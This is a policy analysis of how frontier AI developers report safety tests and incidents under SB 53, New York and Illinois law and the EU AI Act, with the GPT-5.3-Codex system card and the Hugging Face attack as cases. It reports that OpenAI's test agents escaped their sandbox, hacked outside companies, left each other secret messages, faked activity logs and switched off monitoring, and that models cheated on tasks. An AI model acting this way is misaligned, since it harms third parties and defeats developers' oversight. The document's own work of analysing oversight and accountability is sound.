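OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it chose the rating as a precaution because it could not rule the ability out.

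The table compares the card's descriptions of three tests. In the capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench is a public benchmark in which the model attacks web applications that have real vulnerabilities. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the error in a laboratory procedure.

| Detail | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | ProtocolQA |
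|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product name only | Product name only | Product name only |
| Tools | Linux computer with common hacking tools | Remote access to the application, without its source code | No web browsing |
| Number of tasks | Not stated | 34 | 108 |
| Attempts | 16 per task, scored as success within 12 | Three per task, scored as success per attempt | Not stated |
| Elicitation | Tools, many attempts and a method for continuing long tasks | General instructions, with no description of the vulnerability | No special effort described |
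| Uncertainty | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Exclusions | Only professional-level challenges reported | Six of the benchmark's 40 tasks | None mentioned |
| Sample transcripts | None | None | None |
| Outside involvement | Publicly available challenges; OpenAI's own expert rated their difficulty | Public benchmark | Questions adapted from the research group FutureHouse; 19 scientists provided human scores |

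In its CVE-Bench description, OpenAI discloses that it ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of "some infrastructure challenges", which is the kind of fact the invented developer left out. With that disclosed, a reader can calculate how much the six missing tasks might matter. The model succeeded in 90% of its attempts, so its score on the full benchmark would be between 76.5% (0.90 × 34/40), if it failed every attempt at the missing tasks, and 91.5%, if it always solved them.

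A reader can also estimate the sampling error, which OpenAI's description does not give. If all 102 attempts (three at each of 34 tasks) were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 83% to 94%. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 34 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 76% to 96%.

This uncertainty affects OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex with its previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had concluded that the earlier model, which scored 87% on CVE-Bench, lacked the consistency required for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and passed. Because CVE-Bench is OpenAI's test of consistency, the three-point difference seems to have helped change the rating, but it amounts to only about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance.

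The company used a doubtful three-point difference to justify a stricter rating, which is the safer mistake. The difference would deserve much more suspicion if the company had used it to keep a model just below a limit.

#### Attempts and refusals

The capture-the-flag description shows that even a precise-looking number can be unclear. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and recorded the "pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). The usual way to estimate the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, when c of the 16 attempts succeeded, is

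1 − C(16 − c, 12) / C(16, 12)

For a challenge that the model solved once in 16 attempts, this gives 75%. But "best set" could also mean that OpenAI picked the 12 most successful attempts, in which case the same challenge would count as fully solved and the score would measure success in 16 attempts. For a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the expected score would be 46% under the first reading and 56% under the second.

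OpenAI says it uses a different measure for CVE-Bench because a model that succeeds on the first try is more dangerous. An attacker who needs many tries may set off systems that look for repeated attempts. This explanation lets readers judge whether the number of attempts suits the threat.

On a multiple-choice biology test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.3-Codex refused to answer, or gave a deliberately safe partial answer, 8.3% of the time. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, did so 30% of the time, which OpenAI says explains its apparently weaker performance. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, however, it counts refusals as successes.

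The published score can therefore differ by as much as 30 points from the score used for the safety decision. OpenAI's internal rule is sensible because a refusal is weak evidence of what the model knows. OpenAI also publishes the refusal rates, so readers can correct the scores themselves. Without those rates, the card would have made GPT-5.2-Thinking look less capable than it was.

On ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert, who got 42%. OpenAI ran the test without web browsing so that the model could not look up answers. The result is therefore a better measure of the model's knowledge but a worse guide to what customers could do, since they can turn on internet access. No safety decision depended on the result, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology. If OpenAI had used the same score to argue for a lower rating, the lack of browsing would have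 been a serious weakness.

#### What a reader still can't tell

The three descriptions identify the tested model only by its product name, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI tested the version it released. The refusals suggest that at least some biology tests used a version with safety training. Readers also can't calculate a confidence interval for the capture-the-flag test, because the number of challenges is missing.

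Even so, OpenAI disclosed more than SB 53 seems to require. Another developer could say nothing about the excluded tasks, the attempts or the refusals and still have a good argument that it had complied.

### How complete published results are

Reuel and colleagues provide the broadest measurement of normal practice, which can't be inferred from one careful card. Their count of missing test settings covers general benchmarks. They also found that the median benchmark's own documentation covered 10.7% of the fields in their reporting format.

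The researchers built the format from a review of published advice. They selected 52 of 748 candidate papers and extracted 730 recommendations on how to run and report evaluations, with two reviewers coding each one independently. They then interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which items mattered for their work. An automated system fills in the fields from benchmark catalogues, code repositories and papers, so a field may be empty because the system missed something, but such errors are unlikely to account for most of a gap of almost 90%.

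The study gives an example of why these details matter even for a familiar test. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of that benchmark. The score is therefore not directly comparable with another model's score on all the questions in a different version.

The format omits decisions made during the work, such as pilot runs and mid-test changes, which is an important limit for safety evaluations. Reuel and colleagues automated only the items likely to appear in published documents and left those decisions to other methods, such as registering a plan in advance. The invented developer could therefore fill in every field about its 50 tasks without revealing that it had started with 58.

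Their reproducibility check also measures something different from what a reader needs to judge risk, because it covers settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. OpenAI's description of CVE-Bench would probably count as incomplete because it omits the temperature, but it includes the number of attempts and the missing tasks, which are more useful for judging whether the score could be misleading.

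Other researchers have proposed checklists for reporting evaluations, including STREAM. Reuel and colleagues include STREAM in their comparison of existing formats and conclude that no earlier format combines a reporting standard with records of test runs and information about the benchmarks. They also note that developers have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand, so Reuel and colleagues extract the information automatically.

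Automatic extraction only works on what a developer has published, though. A checklist could improve disclosure more if a law or a safety framework required the developer to complete it. The developer already has the numbers of tasks, attempts and exclusions, and could report them in a few lines.

### Testing the released models instead

Researchers who don't trust a developer's figures can test its released models themselves. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way on 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped these under the four main risks in the EU's Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They published their code, data and results.

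The procedure has three stages:

1. The researchers give the model each task as published. They leave this result out of the final score because the model may have seen the task during training.
2. They present the same request in four other ways, for instance with different wording or a different framing.
3. They place it in a simulated job with background documents, earlier conversation and pressure to complete the work.

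When a task has no fixed answer, two AI models grade the responses. Their grades matched those of human graders about as closely as two humans' grades matched each other.

The dashboard then shows either the average of the altered versions or the worst result for each task. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers switched from the average to the worst case. The drop can be so large because a model that responds safely 90% of the time in each of five independent versions of a task will respond safely in all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). A developer could publish the 90% and a critic the 59%, and both could be accurate reports of the same behaviour.

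The worst-case figures may overstate the drop. A human reviewer found that 83% of a sample of altered tasks preserved the original harm, so about one in six may test something else. If an alteration makes a request harmless, a model that helps with it might still be marked as unsafe, and the worst-case score would select that response.

Readers also can't use the scores to check a developer's claims about a model's dangerous capabilities. On the overview page, OpenAI's models score 82.4 out of 100 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the second-best result among nine companies. Yet OpenAI treats its recent models as High in biology. Both can be true because the dashboard largely measures whether a model behaves safely, while OpenAI's rating concerns what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

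Readers may easily miss this distinction. In a small survey by Emmerson and colleagues, 20 of 21 participants said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. A public dashboard is still useful for checking claims about how a released product behaves. To check the invented developer's figure of 12%, outsiders would also need similar hazardous tasks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them.

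### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI, compared the company's published documents with each other instead of testing the model. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, published by Fortune on 10 February, Nolan (2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of SB 53.

The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but, according to the Midas Project, did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

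OpenAI rejected the first step. It said the safeguards are needed only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had tried to clarify what it meant in the system card. It also said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

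#### What the framework requires

The framework is public, so anyone can check this part of the dispute. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could easily have added the condition about autonomy before the release and explained it afterwards, because the act gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a change. The company instead called its statement a clarification, taking the position that the condition had always been there. If the Attorney General disagreed, he could argue that OpenAI had broken its framework as it stood on the day of the release.

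Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, such as the claim that OpenAI had complied, but not a failure to follow the framework. A court might still be reluctant to penalise a developer for choosing one plausible reading of an unclear sentence, which gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague.

#### What the model could do

Outsiders have much less evidence about autonomy. OpenAI relied on "proxy evaluations", which test related abilities, and on the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. According to Nolan, the company has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and is working on better methods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks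 autonomously.

The system card partly supports the critics. OpenAI writes that the model can take on "long-running tasks" and make coherent progress over long periods, and that its cyber results show "proficiency in autonomous operations". These statements don't directly contradict the company's position, because a model might complete a long programming job with occasional human guidance, or attack a simulated network with no defenders, and still be unable to operate alone for days in the real world. But a reader can't tell whether this is true of GPT-5.3-Codex without knowing what the proxy tests measured and what result would have counted as long-range autonomy.

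Judging by its own statements, OpenAI also seems to have used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it relied on the fact that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in imperfect tests. Under the first standard, it would have needed the safeguards unless its tests were good enough to rule that ability out. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to use the same standard for both, and OpenAI could argue that a precaution in one area need not extend to another, but the choice of standard may have decided the outcome.

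Seth and Sankarapu expected this kind of difficulty with SB 53. They compare AI laws and guidelines, rating each by whether independent testers can get the access needed to check the claims it relies on. They put SB 53 in the worst category and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act in the middle one, where special access arrangements could partly close the gap. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement, and they base them on the access that outside testers routinely had in 2024 and 2025. The Midas Project, however, had no special access.

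#### Whether the safeguards were in place

OpenAI's defence, as Nolan reports it, was that the disputed safeguards weren't required. It is unclear whether the company had taken these precautions anyway. The Midas Project said only that it did not appear to have done so. An outsider can't be more definite, because OpenAI could have used safeguards that its system card doesn't mention.

Readers of the public documents could therefore identify a serious legal question but not resolve it. This is still an achievement for SB 53, because without the act, a mismatch between a voluntary framework and a release would have been embarrassing but would not have breached any specific AI law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the act requires so little.

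The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the office accepted OpenAI's reading, it would not have to announce this, so other developers might never learn how officials interpret an ambiguous framework.

### California's enforcement record

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack rests on laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026. His department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit on 16 November.

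The California Attorney General's Office claims in its complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. Some of the allegations would fit SB 53, but the first page of the complaint does not cite it.

There are plausible reasons for choosing the older laws. SB 53's rule on false statements about risk would require the state to connect the company's assurances to catastrophic harm as the act defines it, and the attack on Hugging Face was far less harmful than that. An internal policy may also fall outside the published framework that SB 53 makes binding. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so the state could in principle use it to pursue a breach of SB 53 too.

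The older laws also offer different remedies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

Total penalties under the Unfair Competition Law depend on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests. If each incident counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading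 statement.

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents covered by the investigation, or about a third, Xinhua reports. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He pointed to detailed technical reports and independent reviews the company had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

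The state is using some of OpenAI's publications against it. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress warnings and switch off monitoring. He also cites its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. But the case also includes incidents that OpenAI had not made public, and the state now presents the difference between 27 and 80 as evidence of a lack of transparency.

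## When a safety test itself goes wrong: duties to report incidents

The laws on incident reporting cover only some kinds of incident, and the reports go to governments, so OpenAI could largely choose which of its 80 or so incidents to make public. Last July's attack on Hugging Face and similar events at Anthropic show where the reporting duties begin and how much of a failed test they don't cover.

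### The July incidents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, adds that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Switching off filters is a standard way to elicit a model's full capabilities in a test.

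On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express. Meta reported a similar breakout at about the same time.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission before telling the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

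No published account mentions a filing with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports, so one could have been filed without becoming public.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

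1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

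If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The first three kinds don't fit the attack on Hugging Face because it didn't do enough damage. Nobody reported an injury, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. But OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as sources of catastrophic risk.

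That leaves the fourth kind, which has several conditions, all of which an incident must meet.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means of solving the task. The evidence of deception is now stronger. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI could still question whether the agents meant to mislead the company or only the software that scored the test.

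**Controls or monitoring.** The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but the act requires them to have used deception to get past controls or monitoring. False logs would meet this condition if they made the agents harder to monitor. The case for meeting it would be weaker if the agents escaped by purely technical means and changed the logs for some other reason.

SB 53 excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the requirement that the behavior occur outside such an evaluation is arguably met.

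**Increased catastrophic risk.** This condition is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars in damage, and that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible harm to some degree. But the act requires only that the incident demonstrate a greater risk, so the harm need not have happened yet. A lawyer for the state could argue that the attack, which some 700 agents joined, demonstrated one. However, the act doesn't specify a baseline, so a developer that had already assumed its models could do this might argue that the incident revealed no increase.

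OES thought no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs later that month. Afterwards a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the agents' deception made this incident reportable. An official's opinion at a hearing also wouldn't bind a court or the Attorney General, who enforces the act.

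If the incident qualified and OpenAI had discovered it by its 21 July announcement, the reporting deadline was 5 August at the latest. The company could argue for a later deadline if it found the deception only when it examined the logs.

The case for a mandatory report is weaker for Anthropic. Its models breached more companies, but the fourth kind of incident requires deception of the developer, and press accounts of Anthropic's disclosure don't describe any.

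SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. However, OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Hugging Face would also have had to explain why the incident qualified, which depended on OpenAI's internal logs.

### Faster deadlines in Illinois and New York

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to its emergency management agency and Attorney General, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced that New York's deadline is also 72 hours when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

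Neither New York's nor Illinois's reporting duty was in force in July. New York's starts in 2027, and Illinois's appears to start then too, although the National Law Review gives 2028.

The shorter deadlines would have made little difference. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so a developer unsure whether it has to report to California would be equally unsure in Illinois and New York.

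### The EU's "serious incident"

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require deception, 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

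Commitment 9 of the Code sets specific deadlines for signatories, in the text that the European Commission published:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

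The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code sets a reporting deadline for such breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also caused one of the harms in Article 3(49). According to KQED, it was still unclear in July whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they had taken personal data, the breach might also have infringed privacy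 obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The Commission could reasonably reply that the Code requires readers to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks would serve little purpose if it didn't apply to most of them.

If OpenAI recognised its agents' role on the day Hugging Face announced the breach, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. It had briefed the Commission by then, so it may well have met the deadline, although the officials' account doesn't show whether the briefing contained everything the Code requires.

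Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. If that was a serious breach, OpenAI should have reported it within five days of learning of its models' involvement. It is unclear from the press account when the company learned of it or whether it told the AI Office.

#### The research exemption

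Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act didn't apply to an internal test of an unreleased model, whatever the model did.

The argument is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exemption ends once a model is on the EU market, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased. But according to California's complaint, the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, so the company might reply that it hadn't released the version used in the test.

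The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. The agents reached a real company, but nobody had planned that.

For signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, the Code is a better answer to the exemption. They promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code's first recital says includes development before release. A company could hardly cite the Code as proof of its compliance while ignoring one of the Code's commitments, even if a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

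#### A failed test as a failure of risk assessment

Even if the exemption removes the duty to report, a breach during a test can be evidence that the developer has failed in its separate duties to assess risks and secure its models. The Code counts AI models among the possible "insider threats". A developer whose model escapes from a test has misjudged either the model's ability or the strength of the test environment, and may have made the same mistake about models it has already released. Under the Code, the developer would then have to reconsider whether the justification in its Model Report still holds.

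Developers run tests to discover abilities they don't know about, so a surprise can be a sign that the test worked. This is a fair defence of an unexpectedly high score, but it is less persuasive when the test unexpectedly harms a company that had no part in it. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California also treats the testing itself as the failure.

The Commission had few ways to press the point in July because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Officials said on 31 July that they might follow up "more formally", and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August.

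For the attack on Hugging Face, the position under each set of rules was as follows:

| Rules | Applicable in July 2026? | Was a report required? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Doubtful; depends on deception and increased catastrophic risk |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Not yet; same doubt once in force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Not yet; same doubt once in force |
| EU AI Act alone | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Doubtful; depends on the harm and the research exemption |
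| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Probably, within five days |

### Proposals for a wider duty

California may soon change its definition. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, CalMatters reported. Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI also wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

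Arnold and Llerena would go further than adding loss of control to the list. That term is as hard to define as deception, and a developer often can't tell whether either has occurred until it has investigated. They argue that the duty to report shouldn't depend on the developer already knowing this. They would instead require reports of events likely to change what governments know about the risks: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

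They are less concerned about speed. Only a few of the worst incidents need an immediate response from the police or other authorities, and an early deadline can distract a company from containing the damage. In such cases they suggest a simple notice first and a full report later. With a 48-hour limit, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 23 July at the latest, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were still working on a fuller account. A first report then would have given officials a contact but little information about the test.

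### What an incident report can show about a test

A good incident report has to describe what happened when the developer ran a test, whereas a routine report describes the test largely as designed. Outsiders learned from OpenAI's disclosure that the company had run a hacking test with its filters off and that the agents went looking for the answers. SB 53 doesn't require a system card to mention either fact.

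Arnold and Llerena list what they still want to know, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper: what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the tested versions differed from the public ones, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. These questions all concern how the evaluation was run, and the answers would also help readers interpret OpenAI's other hacking tests.

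An incident can also change the meaning of a score. Suppose the invented developer's model had stolen the answers to three of the six hazardous tasks it solved. Its correct score would be 3 out of 50, or 6%, and the published 12% would overstate its ability at those tasks. But its ability to steal the answers might be more alarming than anything the tasks measured. The model might also have tampered with the software and caused the crash that led the developer to drop eight tasks. Excluding those tasks would then have removed the most important evidence from the test. Both possibilities are plausible, since METR had reported a few months before the attack that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

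The required contents of a report determine how much of this reaches a regulator. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The Code's initial report must include the chain of events and the model involved. Its final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, as well as related patterns such as data on near misses.

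The Code doesn't require a separate report for a near miss, though. If the hypothetical model had tampered with the test software without reaching anyone else's systems, the AI Office might hear about it only after a later, more serious incident. California's form doesn't mention near misses.

Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, both companies might have remained unaware of the intrusion.

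When reporting is voluntary, the developer can also limit what investigators examine. METR and Redwood Research looked at only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Their public report gave a detailed account of what the agents did but much less information about how OpenAI had run the test. A final report under the Code would have to cover the failed safeguards too, but it would go to the AI Office, which would have to keep it confidential.

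## How regulators can test what they are told

A regulator that receives a Model Report or an incident report has only the developer's account of a test. To check that account, officials need the developer's records, access to the model, or both. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand both, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. SB 53 doesn't give California's officials the power to demand either, so they have to rely on general investigative powers they already had.

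### Requests for information

The AI Office will usually start with written questions. Article 91 of the AI Act (official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page) lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers can write the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for any errors in it.

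A request can cover details that the Act's list of required documentation omits. An official could ask the invented developer for its original list of tasks, with any exclusions and the reasons for them. The developer would then have to reveal the eight tasks it had dropped or risk a fine for a false answer. Officials need to know what to ask for, because if they requested only "a description of the evaluation", the developer could repeat what it had already reported.

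### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two possible grounds:

- The AI Office is assessing a developer's compliance, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The AI Office is investigating EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

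If a developer invents a complete set of test records, the AI Office might struggle to show that its answers are insufficient. But the AI Office doesn't need to show this to investigate systemic risk. The Act says it can do so "in particular" after an alert, which suggests that it need not wait for one and could spot-check a model whose paperwork looked perfect.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out what access officials can request. They can ask to use the model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) and to have access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Their access may include every level that the company gives its own employees.

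This range matters because a developer could, in principle, connect the officials' API to a better-behaved version of the model than customers get. This would be much harder to hide from someone who had the weights and could examine the servers.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacity for the connection, so a developer couldn't use a slow link to stop officials from making ten attempts at each task. Where necessary to protect the evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the officials' activity, so that the developer couldn't see their questions.

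Before August 2026, the Commission could examine a model only if the developer volunteered access. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times but had not yet discussed access, according to CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*.

#### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, or find others through an open call or a procurement procedure. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

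A strict rule against such contracts would exclude much of this small field, so the regulation requires the Commission only to take them into account. A developer's objection to an expert can end the appointment by itself only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

#### What the scientific panel can start

The panel has 60 members. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class (RGPD, *Article 90*). An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), which is 31 votes if every seat is filled.

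After an alert, the Commission may use any of its investigative powers once it has informed the AI Board, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer that the panel needs for its own work, and to share the answers. That request must pay due regard to trade secrets, according to Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025). The panel can therefore question a developer's test results before it is ready to issue an alert, though only the Commission can send the questions.

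### Corrective measures and fines

If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to request changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may ask a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the AI Office's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
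- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The EU AI Act's duty to evaluate models is in Article 55, but the clause in Article 93 that lets the Commission order developers to comply doesn't mention Article 55. If officials found that a developer had run a careless test, the Commission could order it to correct its technical documentation but would have no explicit basis in that clause for ordering a new test. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or run the test itself and then demand safeguards. It can also make binding any commitments the developer offers during talks with the AI Office.

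The July regulation adds a faster option. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. This could matter because a Model Report may arrive on the day of release. But officials would have to find evidence of a violation very quickly.

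Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining intentional or negligent conduct: breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a requested measure, refusing access to a model, and failing to answer a request for information properly. The last includes giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

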